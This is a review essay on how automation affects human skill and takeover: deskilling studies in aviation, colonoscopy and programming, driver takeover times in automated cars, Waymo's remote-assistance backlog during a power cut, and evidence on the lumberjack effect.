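Long-haul pilots get much less practice at landing than short-haul pilots. If a pilot flies 800 hours a year and shares the landings equally with one colleague, that pilot makes 40 landings a year on ten-hour flights and 200 on two-hour flights. Long-haul crews often include extra pilots, which reduces each pilot's landings further.

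*Flying the Needles* is good evidence that hand-flying needs recent practice, but weaker evidence about how much of the missing practice is due to automation. Its subtitle attributes the lost skill to flight deck automation, but the study compares long-haul and short-haul fleets. Pilots in both use an autopilot for most of the flight, and long-haul pilots would make few landings even without one. The pilots were also not assigned to fleets at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

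Casner and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying. But they counted only large errors, so a pilot who strayed 200 feet from the assigned altitude still passed. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the deviation itself, which can reveal a loss of precision long before a pilot breaks a limit. Casner and colleagues also had little chance of finding a link, because only two of their 16 pilots ever practised flying from basic instruments alone. All three studies are consistent with hand-flying that becomes rougher without practice but usually remains adequate. "Mostly intact" does not mean that pilots need no practice, and Casner and colleagues themselves recommend some.

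### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI tools can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

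*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the tool was introduced with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

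The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

A before-and-after comparison, however, cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of everything else that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested this extra workload might have caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

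The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients, so they could only partly adjust for this difference. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

A comparison group would have helped show how much of the six-point fall in the Polish centres' detection rate was due to AI. If the rate at similar clinics without AI had fallen by four points over the same winter, AI could account for only about two of the six points.

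Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Yet earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because regular use of AI had made doctors worse in the examinations without it. But a change in the patients would also lower detection rates both with and without AI.

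Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, and during the second period they still did almost half of their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to dismiss other effects of time, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the doctors' skills decayed.

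Their own explanation is that doctors who regularly rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be a change in attention or effort rather than skill, and it could develop within weeks. Either change would harm patients, but the remedies would differ. To tell which had occurred, researchers could ask the doctors to search recorded examinations as carefully as possible. If the doctors found as many adenomas as before, their skill would be intact.

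A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
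|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers took the AI away, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. But the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower limit of 0.76, detection would have fallen to about 23%. The Polish study's interval was 0.53 to 0.89, so a modest decline would fit both studies.

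Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which again points to a lapse in attention rather than a loss of skill. The AI also did not improve the performance of the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it. If they had largely ignored it, they were unlikely to get worse without it.

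Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill in the inexperienced group. They did their later examinations without AI an average of 17 months after the first ones, and they had presumably improved in the meantime.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The researchers who ran that study describe it as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is not enough to conclude that AI has made endoscopists less skilled.

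### Learning with AI help

The Polish endoscopists had learned their skill long before they had AI. People who start with AI may never learn the skill, and this is easier to test than whether existing skills fade, because researchers can decide at random who gets help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such a test with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. All of them regularly used the Python language, and more than half had coded for at least seven years, but none had used Trio.

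Participants had 35 minutes for two coding tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote code to retrieve records and handle the errors when one was missing. Half could also ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. If AI had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

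The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one for people using AI, and had to solve them alone. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

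| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
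| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12, who had let the AI do most of the thinking, averaged about 33% and accounted for the entire loss. The slowest group also learned the least, which suggests that time spent on a task teaches little if the AI solves the problems.

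These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues that avoids this self-selection because the researchers assigned the kind of help at random. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and those students did not do detectably worse on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

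AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test. The gain was 0.24 standard deviations after excluding students whom proctors caught, but only 0.15 after excluding those who admitted it. Whether AI helps or harms learning seems to depend on whether the learner still does the work that teaches the skill. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not an established one, because researchers have randomised the kind of help people get but not the thinking they do.

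Shen and Tamkin's experiment also has limits as a guide to real jobs. The programmers received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn Trio. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, and nobody tested what they remembered a month later. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions. Current AI agents can do the whole job without the programmer asking any questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using them.

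Employers cannot easily see any of this happening. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people scored higher on logic puzzles with AI than they did afterwards on their own. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, argues that a competitive programmer who uses AI to practise better can submit the same work as one who uses it to avoid practising. To tell them apart, an employer has to test them without AI, which can be hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

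### When the teachers leave

A trainee can still catch up later if someone knows how to teach the skill. Experienced operators find much of what they know hard to put into words, and they pass on this tacit knowledge by working alongside beginners. If AI takes over beginners' simple tasks, employers have less reason to hire them. Fan cites economic models of this process and early studies that found that junior hiring fell at firms adopting AI.

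Those studies are evidence that fewer people are starting to learn, but not that there is a shortage of experienced people to teach them. Some juniors may learn the same skills elsewhere, or firms may have cut hiring for other reasons. The loss of skills would take a long time to appear. Suppose a company has 40 engineers who can diagnose a failure without AI, trains no more of them, and loses 5% of those who remain each year. After ten years it still has about 24, probably enough to deal with most emergencies. After twenty it has about 14, many of them close to retirement. Those who remain could make the company look safer than it is, like the first supervisors of an automated plant in Bainbridge's argument.

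Machines can also do some of the teaching. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. An AI coach could make up for a shortage of human teachers, but someone still has to check whether its advice is good. Checking advice about a conversation is easier than checking advice about a rare fault in a chemical plant, where there may be few past cases to learn from.

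### Which lost skills still matter

Some skills are not worth keeping. Most people can no longer calculate a square root by hand, and little harm comes of it. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise argue that if AI reliably spots growths during colonoscopy, doctors can spend less effort searching each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

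This is reasonable in principle, but the Polish study doesn't show that reallocation took place. Detection fell, and nothing else the study measured improved. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, for instance, stayed the same.

To decide which abilities to preserve, it helps to start from a particular failure. Gan and Gan propose that an organisation first specify an error it must detect, then work out what evidence would remain if the automated check were lost, and finally ask whether its staff could keep detecting the error until help or new training took effect. With small changes, this becomes a test for any skill. Operators still need a skill if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

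1. Is there a realistic failure in which someone would have to use it, including one where the machine is wrong but appears to be working?
2. Would every response that doesn't need the skill, such as stopping safely or switching to a backup, be unavailable or much worse?
3. Would it take longer to relearn the skill, or to find someone who has it, than the failure allows?

How much practice an organisation should then pay for is a separate question about costs. Anyone applying the test may first need to divide a broad skill into narrower ones. Programmers, for example, can usually look up the exact spelling of a command when they need it, so remembering it fails the third question. Shen and Tamkin left such details out of their quiz for a similar reason. Recognising that a program does the wrong thing passes that question, at least where no other check would catch the mistake before it did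 harm.

The same is true of the beacon navigation that Casner and colleagues tested. If the navigation computer fails, an airliner may have a second one, and air traffic controllers can often direct the crew by radar. Pilots may therefore have little need to practise tuning beacons, which nearly all of them could still do. But they need to keep track of where they are and what comes next whatever equipment they use, and they can't relearn how to do this during an approach. Most of their serious errors were failures to keep track of these things.

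Whether doctors need to keep practising colonoscopy without AI depends on how the AI fails. If it stops working altogether, the clinic can usually postpone a routine examination, so a breakdown alone gives doctors little reason to keep searching unaided. But if the AI is running and fails to mark a growth, nobody knows to postpone. The doctor has to find the growth during that examination, or it may stay there until the next one, years later.

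## The time an operator needs to take over

An operator who has kept every skill can still fail if the machine hands over too late. A takeover succeeds only if the time needed is shorter than the time available:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(choose) + t(act) < t(available)

The time available to take over ends when harm becomes unavoidable, which can be well before the accident. On Air France 447, it had probably run out by the time the captain returned to the cockpit, almost three minutes before the aircraft hit the sea.

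The same is true on a motorway. At 130 kilometres an hour a car covers about 36 metres a second, so a driver who gets seven seconds' warning of a stationary lorry is about 250 metres away from it. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 36² / (2 × 8), or 81 metres, to stop, so the driver has to start braking within a little under five seconds. If the road is slippery and the car can brake only half as hard, the stopping distance doubles and the driver has about two and a half seconds. Steering around the lorry takes less room, provided the next lane is free.

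### Bainbridge's division of failures by speed

Bainbridge thought the right response to a failure depended on how quickly it develops. In pressurised-water nuclear reactors, for example, some failures develop within a few seconds and without warning. Even an operator who had been running the plant by hand would be no better prepared, because its earlier behaviour gave no sign of the failure. She argued that these failures need a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". She concluded that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

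This rule is strict because it stops a company from filling a gap in its automation by appointing someone to stand by. Bainbridge doesn't say who should decide which costs are unacceptable.

When a failure develops somewhat more slowly, operators may be able to "buy time" with reactions they have practised until they need little thought, such as the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which the crew of Air France 447 did not use. According to Bainbridge, this requires operators to practise often on a realistic simulator, and engineers to understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the practised reactions cover every category of failure. The second condition is harder to meet, because nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. If the response takes more actions than a person can perform in time, she would automate some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised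 operator.

If a process can safely be left for several minutes, the operator has time to diagnose the fault and shut the process down by hand. But the plant operators Bainbridge described took longer than that to get a feel for the process before an ordinary shift.

### Cars to supervise and cars that ask for help

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving. They distinguish two kinds of automated car, using levels defined by the engineering organisation SAE International. In a level 2 car, which is partially automated, the driver has to watch the road and step in without being asked. A level 3 car monitors the road itself, so the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car requests it.

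In a level 2 car, the takeover time starts when something happens on the road. The driver may not notice it or may not act, like the drivers in the Volvo experiment who hit an object they were looking at. In a level 3 car, an alarm alerts the driver to most problems, but the driver may be holding a phone and know nothing about the surrounding traffic.

Drivers turn to other tasks when automation lets them. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed earlier experiments. Drivers completed 12% more tasks on an in-car screen than in manual driving when the car controlled only its speed, and 161% more when it also steered. Drivers using automation could have better situation awareness than manual drivers if they had a reason to look out for objects, but had worse if they were busy with something else.

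### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison of takeover times. It covers 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, measured from the takeover request or the event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Their standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, but individual drivers vary more than this because each average covers a group of drivers.

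Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
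| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for traffic and sound rest on five or fewer studies each.

Drivers take over more slowly when they get a longer warning. Zhang and colleagues explain that they use the extra time, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The longest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. The overall mean therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to. This may also be why older drivers were not clearly slower than younger ones.

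The effect of distraction depends on what the driver is doing. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, a 2018 analysis of 753 takeovers in simulators, found that non-driving tasks explained little of the variation in performance. The time available, the traffic and previous takeovers mattered much more. This fits the table, where looking at something else adds only 0.29 seconds if the hands are free. A driver holding a phone has to put it down and reach for the wheel first.

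A car maker can't use the average takeover time to decide how much warning is enough, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. If every driver got exactly the average of 2.72 seconds, a large share would take over too late. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish a safe warning time. Their averages also leave out people who never responded, which makes takeovers look faster than they were.

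Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that car makers warn each driver early enough to cover the expected takeover time plus a buffer. They use the warning times recommended in earlier studies to calculate an average buffer of six seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

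The six-second figure may reflect which warning times researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested. Several experiments compared four seconds with seven or eight and recommended the longer time, which doesn't show that twelve seconds would be worse. Very long warnings may cause problems, because drivers who see no reason for a request can mistake it for a false alarm. But one of the listed studies tested warnings of up to 60 seconds and reported that ten was acceptable, while another reported that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

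### From the first movement to steady control

Many of these studies count a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A startled driver can do either without knowing what is ahead. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers with little time sometimes responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway in Leeds. On one drive the automation switched itself off every six minutes, and on another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers then had to steer and control the speed themselves for a minute.

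Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after the automation switched off. They made many more over the next 10 to 15 seconds, and their position in the lane varied more. Their steering settled down after about 35 to 40 seconds. At the simulated speed limit of 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. If the automation had switched off because drivers were looking away, their eyes also wandered for longer afterwards.

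Merat and colleagues suggest that drivers need around 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control. Drivers may need less time than this, because nothing on the road forced those in the experiment to hurry. The experiment also didn't compare them with people who had driven by hand throughout, so it shows when their steering stabilised, but it is less certain whether their steering was back to normal by then. Still, a driver who touches the wheel after three seconds may be far from ready for a difficult manoeuvre.

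A study on public roads in Gothenburg suggests the same. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, put 30 Volvo employees in a car that appeared to drive itself. A second driver controlled it from the back seat, using a wheel and pedals the participants couldn't see. Each participant received four requests to take over and had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel.

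When a takeover request came, 37% of participants' gaze was on the road. One second later, only 8% was, because the request had drawn their gaze to the instrument panel, which showed the message and a shrinking red bar. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to its normal level. Part of this delay comes from the display's design, and a request shown in the driver's view of the road might shorten it.

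### Expected requests and real ones

People in experiments know that a request to take over is coming. They have often practised, and may get another request a few minutes later. A driver who has used the automation for months without a request could be much slower.

The simulator results support this objection. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the takeover times came from drivers who had already practised. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars.

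*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 driving a Tesla on English motorways. The median takeover took 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. Drivers may respond faster when the danger is real, but the Tesla drivers also had extra training and could take over with the brake, the wheel or a lever, while those in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen.

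We can learn little from this comparison about how drivers respond when surprised, because the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. Even so, the slowest takeover on the road took 15.4 seconds, long enough to travel more than 550 metres at 130 kilometres an hour. That driver may have been waiting for a good moment, since Eriksson and colleagues had told everyone to take over only when they felt it was safe.

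Larger sets of road data have the opposite weakness, because the failures were real but a test driver's job is to expect them. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google report in which professional test drivers responded to failures in 0.84 seconds on average. These times show how quickly trained, attentive people can respond, not how quickly an ordinary owner watching a film would.

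The Gothenburg drives come closer to ordinary use, because participants could bring a phone or a magazine. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) reports that all 30 drivers in what appears to be the same experiment took over within ten seconds. Where they were looking when the request came mattered more than how many earlier requests they had received. This is some evidence against a large practice effect, but all the drivers had practised several times before the first measured request, and none had been using the automation for more than about six minutes when a request came.

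Driving on a real road therefore doesn't seem to make people slower to take over. Surprise probably does, but these studies can't show by how much. Records from privately owned level 3 cars would be better evidence, especially if they included the takeover requests that drivers never answered.

### One person helping many cars

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over. When its software cannot determine what to do, the car can stop and request help from a person elsewhere. Waymo, which runs such taxis in San Francisco, has "fleet response" agents who answer questions from its cars, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. One agent can serve many cars because most of them need no help most of the time, but the response time then includes any wait for an agent to become free.

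Suppose one agent looks after 20 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes a minute. The agent is busy a third of the time. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait is

ρs / 2(1 − ρ) = (⅓ × 60) / (2 × ⅔) = 15 seconds

where ρ is the share of time the agent is busy and s the time per answer in seconds.

If the traffic lights fail across the city and all 20 cars ask for help at once, the last car waits 19 minutes and the average wait is nine and a half. If each car then drives for five minutes before reaching another failed light and asking again, the queue never clears. The agent releases one car a minute, so about five cars are moving at any time and the other 15 are stopped in the road. The company would need at least four agents to keep up, although one was enough the day before. Sharing a larger team among more cars evens out random peaks, but it doesn't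 help when every car has the same problem at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

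Waymo did not say how many agents were working or how long the cars waited, so we can't tell how much staffing contributed to the queue. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and adding agents would not help a car that can't reach them. The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some may have to move before others can. An agent who handles each request separately might tell a car to go when another robotaxi is blocking it.

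A car that stops and waits gives the agent much more time to take over than a driver has on a motorway. But a stationary car can also do harm, and how soon depends on what is behind it. A ten-minute wait may only annoy other drivers, but even a one-minute wait may be too long for an ambulance crew.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

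Waymo's main technical change gives its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. If cars send fewer requests, queues will be shorter, but agents will have fewer chances to stop a car from making a mistake. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the agents' answers differed from what the car would have done without them, which Waymo did not report.

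## Whether more automation makes recovery from failure worse

When Waymo lets its cars decide to cross dark junctions, a decision an agent used to confirm, it raises the degree of automation. According to a well-known hypothesis, a higher degree of automation makes the system work better on ordinary days but makes people cope worse when the automation fails. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

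### A strong claim and a weaker one

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) restates the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces the operator's workload while the automation works as intended, but makes performance worse when it fails, because the operator has lost more situation awareness. In one of the paper's examples, surgeons use an aid that helps them keep their bearings during an operation. With a more automated version, they should be faster and more accurate while it works, but perform worse when it makes a mistake.

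A weaker claim is that when automation of any degree fails, people perform somewhat worse than if they had been doing the work by hand. A presentation hosted by NASA lists the two claims as separate steps in an argument. In Kessel and Wickens's experiments, people controlling a system noticed changes sooner than people watching it. This supports only the weaker claim, because the experiments tested a single degree of automation.

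The difference matters to a designer deciding how much to automate. If any automation at all adds ten seconds to an operator's response when the automation fails, a designer who has accepted that delay can automate everything without adding to it. But if the delay grows from five seconds to ten and then to thirty as the machine takes over more of the task, the designer has to weigh the benefit of each further step against the extra delay.

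The tree comparison is also ambiguous, because a bigger fall could mean a larger drop in performance or a lower final level. Suppose people score 70 out of 100 with a modest aid and 90 with a powerful one, but score 50 after either aid fails. Users of the powerful aid drop 40 points instead of 20, yet both groups perform equally well after the failure. More automation has made recovery worse only if users of the powerful aid then score below 50.

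### Eighteen experiments turned into ranks

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the hypothesis by combining 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured very different things and rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment, first by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and then by how well people had performed. They treated two conditions as tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

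For each experiment, the researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Without ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better and D the number in which it did worse. Suppose that after a failure people score 70 with a low degree of automation, 80 with a medium degree and 50 with a high one. Medium beats low, but high does worse than both, so C is 1, D is 2 and τ is −0.33. If every step up made performance worse, τ would be −1. Onnasch and colleagues averaged τ across the experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero.

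| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

There is good evidence that more automation helps in routine work, but much less evidence that it makes performance worse when the automation fails. Only nine experiments required people to take a task back after the automation had broken down completely. Performance with more automation was worse in five of them, practically the same in three, and better in one.

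The significance tests were also lenient because they were one-tailed. They tested for an effect only in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. With ordinary two-tailed tests, the p-values would be about 0.06 for the return to manual control and 0.10 for situation awareness. Onnasch and colleagues list critical values for an even looser one-tailed threshold of 10%, although they starred only results below 5%. The workload result doesn't meet even the 10% threshold, because its test statistic (t = −1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11. The published value of 0.056 is probably a mistake.

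A correlation of −0.337 does not measure how much worse people performed. Two experiments could both score −1 even if the most automated group took a second longer to recover in one and lost the spacecraft in the other. The method may also understate how often more automation does harm, because it treats every non-significant difference as a tie, and many real differences are not significant in small experiments.

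The result for situation awareness has another weakness. Onnasch and colleagues counted some errors, such as following an aid's wrong advice, as signs that people had lost awareness. Dekker criticized accident investigators for circular reasoning, and the same criticism could apply here.

### The step from analysing to choosing

Onnasch and colleagues suggested that most of the harm comes when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. In the AutoCAMS life-support simulation, this is the step from an aid that only diagnosed faults to one that also listed the repairs. People remember things better when they produce them themselves, so operators who still choose the actions should understand the system better when they have to work without the automation.

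Six of the 18 experiments had conditions on both sides of this boundary. In these six, the average correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown reached −0.90.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Manzey, Onnasch and Juliane Reichenbach ran both, and one is the AutoCAMS study. The average for the other seven experiments that measured manual recovery is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

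The other seven experiments did not cross the boundary, so Onnasch and colleagues would predict a weak effect for them. But that also means that most of the evidence for the strong claim comes from one group of researchers, and they noticed the boundary only after looking at the results. Someone else would need to test it in new experiments.

Sarter and Schroeder's study of icing offers some independent support, because wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended an action. Onnasch and colleagues could not include this result in their figure for manual recovery, because the aid gave the pilots wrong advice rather than breaking down and leaving them to do the task themselves.

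Endsley and Kiris proposed medium levels of automation as a compromise. Onnasch and colleagues doubted this advice because they found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. They recommended that operators keep at least some role in choosing and carrying out actions where manual recovery is a serious concern.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Nearly all of the participants in these experiments were students. In 2018, Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Of those four, only a study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the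 lumberjack effect might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but doubted that it held for complex work.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation makes recovery from failure worse. They reanalysed an experiment that the Halden Reactor Project in Norway had run in 2002 for other purposes, with professional operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear plant. Eight three-person crews each worked under four conditions. In one they followed procedures by hand, and in the other three a computerised system took over increasing amounts of the work.

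Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system. One of 16 pilot valves failed, which left a relief valve stuck open. The crew had to close a separate block valve to stop the flow. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown activated the relief system again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve each time. If they were slow, the plant could cool too quickly and lose coolant.

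The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly crews responded, how well they performed or how heavy their workload felt. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning, listed those ratings as support for the lumberjack effect.

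The presentation also describes a similar experiment in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not significantly worsen performance when a failure occurred. However, the published statistics imply only about six participants. They worked alone, were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, and did not have to use the automated procedures.

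In a third study, in 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped with faults. Experts examined 17 events in which crews had probably fallen out of the loop, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected. Nobody ran the same plant with less automation for comparison, so the study shows at most that high automation does not always worsen performance.

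Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether anyone can rank real plants by degree of automation, as the lumberjack effect requires. Experts had sorted six nuclear scenarios into high and low automation. When the researchers tried to reproduce this ranking by counting and timing the automatic actions in each scenario, they could justify almost any order, depending on the formula they used. Similarly, several airlines abandoned policies based on a fixed ranking of automation levels because pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director on or off separately, according to a US aviation report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote.

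### A failed valve or failed automation

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear study. The most important is that a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. To test the lumberjack effect, they argued, the experimenters should have removed the procedure system or made it give wrong advice. An aid designed to help crews manage faults may well make them better at it while the aid is working. Similarly, to find out whether drivers have become too dependent on satellite navigation, we would switch it off, not close a road.

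Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier analysis of the same data gives this objection some support. In their 2018 table of results, they put the crews' performance in the column for routine work and left the column for a return to manual control empty.

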